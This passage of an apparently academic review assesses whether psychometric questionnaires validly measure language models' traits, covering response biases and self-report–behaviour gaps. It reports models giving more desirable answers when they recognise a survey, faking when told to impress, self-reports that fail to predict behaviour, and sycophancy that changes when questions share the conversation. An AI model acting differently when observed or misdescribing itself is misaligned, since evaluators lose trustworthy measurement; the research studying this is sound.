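Schwartz has a different remedy. In a chapter for the European Social Survey (2023), he calls it critical to correct for differences in how people use the scale, either by treating each respondent's average answer as a covariate or by centering. Centering means subtracting the respondent's average over all items from each value score. If a uniform bias *b* raises every answer, it raises the average equally and cancels:

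$$(\theta_{v} + b) - (\bar{\theta} + b) = \theta_{v} - \bar{\theta}$$

A model might score 4.5 on benevolence and average 4.0 over a whole questionnaire with a six-point scale. A second model with the same priorities might answer every item 0.8 higher, so that it scores 5.3 and averages 4.8. Both would have a centered benevolence score of +0.5.

Centering cancels the bias exactly only when every score has room on the scale to shift by the full amount. A model whose unbiased benevolence score is 5.6 can rise by at most 0.4, so a bias of 0.8 lowers its centered score. Centering also does not remove desirability bias, which raises benevolence scores more than power scores. Schwartz cites studies from Finland and Israel in which socially desirable responding did not distort people's reports of their values, but these are not evidence about models.

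Centering also discards information. The average it removes, $\bar{\theta} + b$, combines the overall importance that the respondent gives to values with the bias, and the two cannot be separated without reversed items. If training made a model care more about all ten values by the same amount, its centered scores would not change. Schwartz accepts this because he thinks behavior depends on trade-offs between values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes relative priority as usually the more useful quantity. But a developer cannot use it to determine whether a model has become less benevolent in absolute terms.

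In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) measured how centering affects later analyses. Centering made the values fit Schwartz's circle better in all six of their human samples, but it weakened positive correlations with other variables and strengthened negative ones. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, self-direction correlated at 0.23 with having a sense of direction in life before centering and at 0.11 afterwards. Tradition's correlation with good health went from −0.10 to −0.22. A centered tradition score is high partly when the other values are low, so the second change doesn't mean that the link between tradition and poor health is stronger than it looked.

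The discarded average correlated at 0.22 with a sense of direction, and Borg and Bardi suggest that it measures how strongly values guide a person's life. A habit of giving high answers could also produce some of this correlation, so it is still unclear what the average measures. This explanation is more plausible for models, where the habit seems to be much stronger.

Centering also causes purely arithmetical problems. It gives ten unrelated scores with equal variances an average correlation of −0.11. It also makes the items add up to zero for every respondent, so any item can be calculated from the others, and an ordinary confirmatory factor analysis of the whole questionnaire cannot run. GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, recommends centered scores for comparing groups and for correlating values with other variables, while Borg and Bardi favor raw scores for predicting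 other variables. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), allows centering for some analyses and not for others.

A study of models could report scores both before and after centering. If two models differ in benevolence before centering but not after, the difference may come from how they use the scale. Writing reversed portraits would be more informative but harder. Schwartz gave his scale four options for "like me" and two for "not like me" because people use the positive side more. Its numerical midpoint, between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me", is therefore not neutral, and researchers would have to decide what counts as zero bias.

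### Telling a model to make a good impression

Reversed items cannot detect socially desirable responding, so psychologists use instructed faking. They give people the same questionnaire twice, asking them once to answer honestly and once to make a good impression, and measure how much the scores change. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

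Each model played 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. The researchers drew these profiles at random, with traits correlated much as they are in people, and turned them into descriptions such as "extremely" or "a bit" talkative. The model rated 60 statements as each persona on a seven-point scale, under both instructions. The effect size was the average shift between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, signed so that positive values mean a more desirable profile.

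When told to look good, the personas became more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and less neurotic. Scores moved significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The effects were about as large as in a meta-analysis of people given similar instructions, but the comparison is loose, partly because the human studies used many different questionnaires. The effect size is also larger when the personas vary less. If every persona shifts by about 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is 2, even though the shift is small.

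Okada and colleagues then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs and asked respondents which statement in each pair fits better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. The two statements measure different traits but are about equally desirable, so a respondent trying to look good has little reason to choose one over the other. For example, one pair sets being the life of the party against enjoying wild flights of fantasy.

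GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated desirability on a scale from 1 to 9. An optimization program chose the pairs so that the ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18. This is a little awkward because both models were also under test, and the pairs were matched on their own ratings. However, both models' ratings of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with published human ratings.

Forced choice usually ties one trait's score to another's. The researchers avoided this with a statistical model of hidden utilities, in which a statement's utility depends on the persona's trait level and the answer depends on the scaled difference:

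$$\eta = \frac{u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{left}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The larger $\eta$ is, the more the persona favors the statement on the right. Fitting this to all the answers gives trait scores on a common scale. The researchers also randomized which statement appeared on the left, so that a tendency to choose one side would not favor any particular trait.

In this format only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, but the scores matched the profiles the researchers had assigned to the personas less closely. The correlation was still 0.50 or higher for most models, though it was often higher in the single-statement format. Part of the difference is probably due to the number of answers, because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

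The experiment shows that models can fake their answers on ordinary rating scales when told to. It doesn't show how much they fake without being asked, because a model that raises its scores under the second instruction is following the prompt. The "honest" condition doesn't measure default behavior either, because every persona had a prescribed personality.

### Do models lean towards yes or no?

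Research on whether models lean toward agreeing or disagreeing has been confusing. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for human response biases, including agreement bias, using 2,578 pairs of survey questions. The models mostly did not show these biases. Training with human feedback made them less sensitive to question changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that should not matter, such as typos.

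In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun (2025) objected that only 176 of those questions concerned agreement. Tjuatja and colleagues had also added phrases like "wouldn't you say", which make "yes" and "no" ambiguous. Braun asked five models 37,975 variants of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two labels, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

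Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing, and found no clear pattern in the other two languages. The plain yes/no questions fit this conclusion, with 31% to 203% more rejections than the neutral version, depending on the model, but the questions with "disagree" do not. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means accepting the clause, so these answers should be compared with the model's acceptances in the neutral version. Braun compared them with its rejections. Gemma 2 answered "no" 1,605 times, which looks like a large increase over its 409 neutral rejections. But it had accepted the statement 2,985 times in the neutral version, so it would have answered "no" far more often if its answers had been consistent.

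The "agree" and "disagree" questions work like forward and reversed items, so one can average the "yes" answers to the two. A respondent who attends only to content says "yes" to one exactly when it says "no" to the other, which gives an average of 50%. These are the percentages for Braun's English questions:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
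| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this calculation, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. All five accepted the statement most often under the neutral wording. But the accepting label always came first in that version, so a preference for the first option may explain the difference.

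A newer study provides clearer evidence because its questions have correct answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 simple problems, such as whether someone who will probably come to a party might come. The wording varied so that the correct answer was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". Each model's score was the lower of its accuracies on the two sets, so a model that always said "yes" would score zero. Only 9 of the 29 beat chance. Most had a fixed preference for one answer, but models differed in which answer they preferred.

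That agrees with Meyer and colleagues, who found some models biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. It also explains why studies that test few models find different biases. A researcher who tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues did in 2023, would find a bias of 1.5 points towards agreement and might mistake it for a general property of language models.

### Desirability or direction

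Other researchers consider desirability the main problem. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many items of a 100-item Big Five inventory each prompt contained. When GPT-4 was given 20 items at once, its scores were on average 0.82 points (1.20 standard deviations of human scores) more desirable than when it was given one at a time. Its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The other models showed the same pattern, and among them it was stronger in the larger and newer ones. Paraphrasing the items or changing their order made little difference.

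Agreement bias cannot explain most of the shift in GPT-4's scores. The scores shifted in the desirable direction by 0.76 points with only forward-keyed items and by 0.37 points with only reversed items. A growing tendency to agree would have shifted the reversed-item scores the other way. The difference between the two figures could reflect some agreement bias in addition to desirability bias.

Meyer and colleagues argue that desirability cannot explain their results because it would appear in the trait component, which accounts for only 10% to 19% of the differences between models. This argument is sound for differences between models, but their percentages do not measure a desirability bias that all models share. If every model shifted one point towards agreeableness, the correlation between forward and reversed means would stay the same, because adding a constant does not affect a correlation.

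Their data also limit how large such a bias could be, because the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale. But the researchers presented each item in its own conversation, and Salecha and colleagues also found scores near the midpoint under that condition, with GPT-4's five scores ranging from 2.87 to 3.64. The two studies are therefore compatible. Item direction seems to explain most of the differences between models, while desirability shifts many models' scores together once they see several items.

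Desirability bias can also create differences between models if some have more of it than others. Plisiecki and colleagues found that an item's social desirability helped to predict how it related to the component shared by their 45 questionnaires. Which bias matters more depends on the comparison. Direction is the main risk when ranking models on a one-sided scale, while desirability is the main risk when claiming that a model is more agreeable than people based on a whole inventory given in one prompt.

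### Recognizing a questionnaire

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models inferring that someone is evaluating them. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Models that recognized the survey more often also tended to shift more. When the researchers told GPT-4 outright that it was taking a Big Five survey, its scores became more desirable even with a single item, by about as much as when it saw five.

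The last result is the strongest, because the researchers changed only what they told the model about the test. But the words "personality survey" may have led the model to reproduce how people in the training data fill in such surveys, which is favorably, rather than to try to impress whoever reads the answers. A useful control would be to tell the model that it is taking a survey but that nobody will judge the answers. If the shift shrank, the idea of evaluation would explain part of the original shift.

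Psychologists often try to hide the purpose of a test, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this works on language models. The study used vignettes, short descriptions of a person or situation in which several attributes vary at once. Earlier research suggests that vignettes reduce socially desirable answers in people because respondents cannot easily see which attribute the researcher cares about. In one experiment, respondents said how close a relationship they could imagine with a person, from "should not come to Germany" to "family member".

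About 500 people took part in each of four experiments, and eleven open models rated the same vignettes. People rated Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries as more distant. Several models did the opposite, rating people from Syria as closer than people from Poland or Ukraine. Yet the researchers report that negative biases against marginalized groups persisted in less explicit tasks. They conclude that vignettes do not reduce social desirability bias in models as they do in people. This bias was strongest in instruction-tuned models and for attributes such as gender and race.

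This weakens the idea that models have to recognize a test before they give desirable answers. Weeber and colleagues suspect that mentioning a marginalized group is enough to trigger behavior learned in post-training. If so, a model might answer the same way when an employer asks it to assess a real applicant, and its desirable answers would be a fair sample of its behavior when the group is named. They would mislead only someone who expected the same behavior when the group is hinted at.

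### Where response sets enter a COSMIN review

COSMIN has no separate property for response sets, so their effects are spread over several ratings.

| Property | Effect of a stable directional bias |
|---|---|
| Structural validity | Imitates a single factor on a one-sided scale, and can split forward from reversed items on a balanced one |
| Internal consistency | Raises alpha on a one-sided scale and lowers it on a balanced one |
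| Measurement invariance | Shifts the intercepts in one group, for example in models compared with people |
| Reliability | Counts as a real difference between respondents |
| Measurement error | Has no effect, because the bias does not vary between administrations |
| Construct validity | Makes unrelated one-sided scales correlate |

Suppose a panel has judged ten forward-keyed items relevant, complete and clear, but models' answers depend only on each model's directional bias and some noise. One factor will fit the answers well, alpha can reach 0.94, and repeated administrations will agree. Content validity, structural validity, internal consistency and reliability would all be rated "sufficient". The rule that alpha counts only with evidence of a single dimension does not prevent this, because the bias is itself a single dimension.

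A reviewer would have to catch the problem under measurement invariance or construct validity, and construct validity is the better place because an invariance test cannot detect a uniform shift in all intercepts. COSMIN lets the reviewer test any reasonable hypothesis set in advance, and two are easy to test on models. Once the reversed items are rescored, the forward and reversed halves of a scale should correlate positively. If developers intend to use the questionnaire in settings where models might try to make a good impression, scores should also change little when the instructions ask for one.

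For default models on the 300-item Big Five inventory, the first hypothesis fails on all five traits, so construct validity would be "insufficient" on this evidence. The sample of 56 models lowers the certainty by one level, and it may be lower still because some of the models are related. For the personas of Okada and colleagues, the second hypothesis fails in all 45 cases with single statements but holds in 41 of 45 (91%) with matched pairs. The matched-pair result exceeds COSMIN's 75% threshold, though a non-significant shift among 50 personas can still be large enough to matter. Schwartz's questionnaire remains "indeterminate" on both hypotheses until models are tested with reversed portraits and with instructions to fake.

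## Comparisons of answers with behaviour: criterion and construct validity

A model's answers can be consistent across forward and reversed items and free of social desirability bias, yet still not match its behaviour. Developers want the scores mainly to predict behaviour, so several research groups have compared the two.

### Why behavior is not a gold standard

There is no gold standard for measuring a model's values comparable to the clinical interview for diagnosing depression. Behavior is the obvious candidate, but any behavioral test covers only a few situations and scores them by a rule somebody chose.

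In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues used a dilemma in which an employee asks whether to report an underperforming colleague. They count advice to report the colleague as loyal to the group, though a reasonable person could call it disloyal. If a model's questionnaire score for loyalty disagrees with its advice, either measure could be wrong.

Under COSMIN, most comparisons with behaviour count as tests of construct validity. They therefore pass if at least 75% of the results match the predictions, and do not have to reach the 0.70 correlation required for comparisons with a gold standard.

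Narrow claims are an exception. A developer who only wants to predict how often a model deletes files without permission can count the deletions, and that count is a fair gold standard. None of the studies below makes a claim this narrow.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The sexism inventory separates hostile sexism, such as the belief that women try to control men, from benevolent sexism, such as the belief that women need men's protection. Each model counted as one respondent and took every test five times.

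The researchers checked reliability in three ways, each time measuring the share of answers that stayed the same. When they replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark, at least 75% of answers stayed the same in most models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed more answers. The share that stayed the same fell to 0.19 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the sexism inventory, and to zero for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, on the racism scale.

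When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as 144 Americans who took both versions. Matching that rate is a lenient standard. Llama 3.3 70B kept only 41% of its answers on the reworded sexism inventory, compared with 76% when the options were in reverse order. These figures leave reliability "indeterminate" under COSMIN, as do the percentages of unchanged answers that Shu and colleagues reported.

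For validity, the researchers first predicted three correlations between the tests, based on research with people. All three had the predicted direction and roughly the predicted size:

- Sexism and racism correlated at 0.47.
- Benevolent sexism and respect for authority correlated at 0.43.
- Hostile sexism and concern for fairness correlated at −0.37.

With 17 models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, and none of the three does. A tendency to give socially approved answers could also produce all three correlations, since it would lower scores for sexism, racism and authority and raise scores for fairness.

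The researchers then compared each test with a task in which the same attitude might show.

**Reference letters.** Each model wrote 48 letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with matching ages and occupations. A program counted words from five lists, three of them stereotypically male (such as "brilliant") and two stereotypically female (such as "warm"). For a female list, the score is an odds ratio:

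$$OR = \frac{w_f/(T_f-w_f)}{w_m/(T_m-w_m)}$$

Here $w$ is the number of listed words and $T$ the total number of words, both counted in the letters for women (*f*) or men (*m*). For a male list the ratio is inverted, so a value above 1 always means the letters follow the stereotype. The sexism score is the average over the five lists.

The list of "communal" words has a serious flaw, because it includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Letters about women therefore contain more of the listed words even when the model is even-handed. Suppose two 300-word letters differ only in name and pronouns, and each contains ten other communal words. Kelly's letter uses "her" 12 times, while Joseph's uses "him" 4 times and "his" 8 times. The odds ratio is then (22/278)/(14/286) ≈ 1.62 instead of 1. Averaging over five lists reduces the error to about 0.12, but its size still depends on how often a model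 writes pronouns instead of names.

In the housing advice test, a user who says they are white or Black asks where to live in one of ten American cities, and the model picks five neighborhoods from a list of 20. Each neighborhood has a score based on seven census indicators, such as median income and unemployment. The test measures racism by how much better the neighborhoods recommended to white users score than those recommended to Black users.

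The models gave advice on 227 moral dilemmas about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favored the action that affirms the value at stake. Its judgments matched human judgments for 88 of 100 answers.

One model could not follow the instructions for these tasks, which left 16 models. Sexism and racism scores both correlated negatively with behavior, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave with more prejudice. For the five moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but favor white users more in their housing advice.

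Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items like "Women are too easily offended" activate safety training, while a request for a letter does not. This explanation is plausible, but the flawed word list makes the sexism result less certain than the racism result.

### How the choice of hypotheses decides the rating

The study has ten hypotheses, three about other tests and seven about behavior. The researchers predicted a positive correlation for each of the seven but set no minimum size. In the tally below, a weak positive correlation counts as a failure, as their conclusion implies.

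| Hypotheses counted | Confirmed | COSMIN rating for construct validity |
|---|---|---|
| The three about other tests | 3 of 3 | Sufficient |
| The seven about behavior | 0 of 7 | Insufficient |
| All ten | 3 of 10 | Neither, because only 70% fail |
| The four that involve the sexism inventory | 3 of 4 | Sufficient |

In the last row, the sexism inventory meets all three hypotheses about other tests but fails the only one about behaviour, because its score predicted the letters in the wrong direction. It still reaches exactly 75%. A researcher could get almost any questionnaire to 75% by adding easy hypotheses about similar questionnaires.

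COSMIN's requirement to fix hypotheses beforehand helps only if the hypotheses fit the intended use. A developer who wants to treat a low sexism score as a sign that a model writes fair letters should list the hypotheses about behavior separately and state how strong each correlation must be.

### Items written for models

Perhaps questionnaires fail to predict models' behavior because human traits are the wrong way to describe models. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Models rate their agreement with 240 of the items on a five-point scale, and the other 60 describe a scenario with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30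 times.

An exploratory factor analysis of the agreement items gave five factors, which together kept 100 of the items:

- engagement (adapting to users and showing enthusiasm), which Contreras calls responsiveness, a word that COSMIN uses for something else
- deference
- guardedness
- boldness
- verbosity

The factors were almost the same in the first 15 runs as in the last 15, with loadings at least 0.957 similar on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the same 25 models produced both halves, so this does not show that other models would yield the same factors. The model fit misses COSMIN's thresholds, with a CFI of 0.646 and an RMSEA of 0.072. Structural validity is therefore rated insufficient, and internal consistency is rated indeterminate despite alphas of 0.93 to 0.97.

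To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on all five factors. Three language models also rated the responses, but none rated responses from its own developer's models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
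|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because people and model judges largely agreed on which models were guarded. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

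Simple text counts gave much the same result. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

Each human rating averages over all 20 requests, but Contreras chose only four of them to bring out each factor. Including the other 16 could hide a real link between answers and behaviour. Using only the four relevant requests gave an average correlation of 0.01, but this result means little because there were so few ratings per model.

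The COSMIN rating again depends on the hypotheses. If each correlation had to reach 0.30, only verbosity would pass and construct validity would be insufficient. If a positive sign were enough, three of the five would pass, and the rating would be neither sufficient nor insufficient. Contreras preregistered the study's design, but the analysis still changed. An earlier version scored some items in the wrong direction and showed a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared after the correction.

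### Correcting for unreliability

A low correlation can also come from a noisy measure of behavior. Random noise increases the variance of a measure but does not change how it covaries with anything else, so it makes correlations smaller. If $R_x$ is the reliability of the questionnaire and $R_y$ that of the behavioral measure, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Contreras estimated $R_y$ by repeatedly splitting each model's human ratings into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed across models. For verbosity it was only 0.31. Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire that measured exactly the right thing would then have an expected correlation of

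$$1 \times \sqrt{1 \times 0.31} \approx 0.56$$

A correlation of 0.70 is therefore impossible except by luck in a small sample. The behavioral measure would need a reliability of at least 0.49, because √0.49 = 0.70. Deference (0.31) and engagement (0.47) also fall short. Treating these human ratings as a gold standard and applying COSMIN's pass mark would mean rejecting every possible questionnaire for three of the five factors.

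Dividing the observed correlation by its ceiling gives an estimate of the correlation without noise. For verbosity this is 0.40/0.56 ≈ 0.71, which would pass, but the correction also magnifies sampling error. The confidence interval for the observed correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25. The data are therefore compatible with both no relationship and a perfect one. The corrected correlations for the other four factors are between −0.18 and 0.26, so noisy ratings do not explain why they are low.

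The correction can also make a less reliable questionnaire look more valid. Contreras estimated the questionnaire's reliability, $R_x$, from repeated runs of the same prompts, where it was at least 0.965. But the agreement items and the scenario items, written for the same 12 topics, produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. If reliability across prompts were 0.70, the ceiling for verbosity would fall to √(0.70 × 0.31) ≈ 0.47 and the corrected correlation would rise to 0.86. Developers have to work with the questionnaire's noisy scores, so they should correct only for noise in the behavioral measure.

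Collecting more ratings would be better than applying a correction. If new ratings were as informative as the existing ones, increasing the number per model from about 37 to about 190 would raise the reliability for verbosity from 0.31 to 0.70. For 25 models, that is about 4,800 ratings, which would cost around $2,000 at the rate Contreras paid. The new ratings would also need to cover more requests, because extra ratings of the same few responses would add much less information.

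### Model judges can agree with self-reports for the wrong reason

Human ratings are slow to collect, so many researchers have a language model judge behaviour instead. Contreras found that self-reported engagement correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly valid.

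The self-reports may agree with the model judges' ratings because the judges and the tested models learned similar ideas in training about how a helpful assistant sounds, a standard that people do not share. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks do not explain the agreement, since controlling for them raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.67. Adding more model judges would not help if they all share the same standard.

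The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for having five factors. The judges also agreed fairly well with people about engagement (0.59). Still, checking a sample of judgments against human ratings takes little effort compared with the harm of trusting the wrong validation.

The risk is smaller when a judge only has to identify which of two actions a response recommends, because a shared idea of good behavior can influence that judgment less than it can influence a rating of how engaging a response is.

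### Advice in realistic dilemmas

Contreras compared broad self-descriptions with 20 requests, so the items and the behaviour may have covered different things. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the two much more closely. They reworded 155 questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, an item about putting oneself in the shoes of someone who has caused upset became a recommendation that people do so.

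A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,262 remained. In one, a sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged it preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the statements and gave advice on the dilemmas, 20 times each. They had to recommend one of the two actions in at most two sentences. To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a clear social norm might otherwise determine the answer.

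All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports also often failed to predict which models' advice would show more of a trait. Even within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably come with more advice in line with it, and for several traits it tended to come with less.

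The result for impulsiveness is the most striking but not the most convincing, because the midpoint of an agreement scale is not equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice. The researchers had the dilemmas written so that both actions were plausible, so someone who generally thinks before acting might still choose the faster option in half of them.

The failure to predict rankings is better evidence, but it is also weakened if models hardly differ in their advice. There is then little for a questionnaire to predict, and correlations between models will be low even for a good questionnaire. When Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled one response from each of ten models, on average at least 83% of the responses recommended the same action, even when people were evenly divided. The comparison within each model also failed, and it does not depend on differences between models.

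The researchers present these comparisons as plots without correlation coefficients, so a COSMIN reviewer could not count how many hypotheses passed.

### Specific intentions in a shared conversation

The best evidence that self-reports can predict behavior comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Some of these researchers had earlier found that models' personality scores did not predict their choices, and they suspected that the Big Five traits were too broad. Even in people, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed 0.20. The theory of planned behavior, which is established in psychology, instead focuses on intentions to take a specific action in a specific situation. People's intentions of this kind correlate with their behavior at about 0.47.

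Eleven models answered questions of this kind and then did four tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Behavior measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Turns over cards that bring gains or losses | Number of cards |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again | How often the answer changes |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice | Accuracy and stability of the confidence ratings |
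| Implicit bias | Takes a word association test | Strength of stereotyped associations |

Each set of questions concerned one of two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. The researchers scored the behaviour by how well it followed the policy in the questions. They combined the two policies with three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts, which gave 54 conditions per model. They correlated answers with behaviour across these conditions within each model and averaged the correlations over models.

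When models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, close to the figure for people. Including implicit bias lowered the average to 0.25, because models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias. On the first three tasks, the Big Five traits that correlated best with behaviour reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

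The researchers then moved the task to a new conversation, where the model could not see its earlier answers.

| Task and scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation over all the tasks. For sycophancy, the correlation weakened mainly because the models' behavior changed. Their self-reports were fairly similar in both setups, but several models almost never changed their answers when they had stated their intentions earlier in the same conversation, and changed them 75% to 100% of the time when tested in a separate one. Asking the questions had changed the behavior they were supposed to predict. A safety team that asked about sycophancy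 and tested it in the same conversation could greatly underestimate the problem.

Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable from one conversation to the next, but it did not restore the lost correlations in any of the other nine models. It reduced the correlation for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38.

### How strong the positive result is

The correlations for people and models are similar in size but measure different things. The human correlation of 0.47 means that people with stronger intentions tend to act on them more than other people do. The correlation of 0.40 means that a given model's behavior tends to follow its stated intentions as the conditions change. A model's behavior could follow its stated intentions perfectly in this sense, and the model could still be more sycophantic than another with weaker stated intentions to resist pressure. When Kocielnik and colleagues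 compared the averages of the 11 models, they found little relation between planned-behavior scores and behavior.

The changing policies may also create part of the correlation. If a model endorses one policy more than the other and then acts in line with whichever policy the questions mention, pooling the two can produce a correlation even if the model has no stable tendency. The researchers checked whether a larger difference in self-report between the two policies went with a larger difference in behavior. The correlation was 0.46 for risk-taking and −0.02 for sycophancy. The check does not work for honesty because its two policies are not opposites.

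COSMIN reviewers would also ask which scales the researchers chose beforehand. The main list of hypotheses pairs risk-taking with perceived control and sycophancy with perceived social pressure. In a shared conversation, those scales gave correlations of only 0.14 and 0.19, compared with 0.22 and 0.47 for intention. The overall figure of 0.40 includes both kinds of scale, so the choice does not inflate it. But the appendix links risk-taking to attitude and honesty to perceived control, the reverse of the main list, so it is unclear which predictions came first.

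Of the 77 combinations of model, task and scale, 41 (53%) had a significant correlation in the expected direction. If each combination counts as a hypothesis, construct validity is therefore neither sufficient nor insufficient, even under the most favorable conditions.

### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

Specific questions and a shared conversation both seem to matter, and neither was enough alone in most cases.

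| Comparison | Questions closely match the behavior | Shared conversation | What the correlations compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | No | No | Models | Negative or weak |
| Contreras | Partly | No | Models | 0.09 on average |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Yes | No | Models, and statements within a model | Inconsistent |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, Big Five | No | Yes | Conditions within a model | 0.06 to 0.07 at best |
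| Kocielnik and colleagues, planned behavior | Yes | Yes | Conditions within a model | 0.40 on three tasks |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, planned behavior | Yes | No | Conditions within a model | From −0.07 for sycophancy to 0.53 for honesty |

Honesty is the only task with a substantial positive correlation in separate conversations. Its behavioral score is based on the model's own confidence ratings, so it is closer to a self-report than measures based on turning over cards or changing an answer. The correlation may partly reflect consistent use of rating scales.

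None of the four studies in the table compared many models on specific intentions and matching actions, as opposed to advice, while measuring the two in separate conversations. Developers need this comparison most, because they want to choose between models before deployment, and users will not begin each conversation with a questionnaire. Contreras estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Such a study would also need a reliable measure of the behaviour and a minimum correlation set in advance.

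## Changing a model and measuring again: responsiveness

A questionnaire that cannot show which of two models is more risk-seeking might still show that one model has become more risk-seeking since its last update. If the questionnaire overstates the model's risk-seeking by the same amount before and after the update, the error cancels when a developer subtracts one score from the other. But training can change the error as well as the disposition. A model that has learned to agree more readily will seem to have gained every trait measured by forward-keyed items, where agreeing raises the score.

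For this reason Mokkink and colleagues treat responsiveness as the validity of a change in score.

### Why a large change proves little

Many clinicians judge responsiveness by the effect size, which is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores. *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness* (Angst, 2011) defended this practice against COSMIN, which calls it inappropriate. The COSMIN group replied with an example in which a treatment should have a moderate effect, and three questionnaires for the same construct give effect sizes of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15. The second questionnaire is probably the best, because the first seems to exaggerate the change and the third seems to miss most of it.

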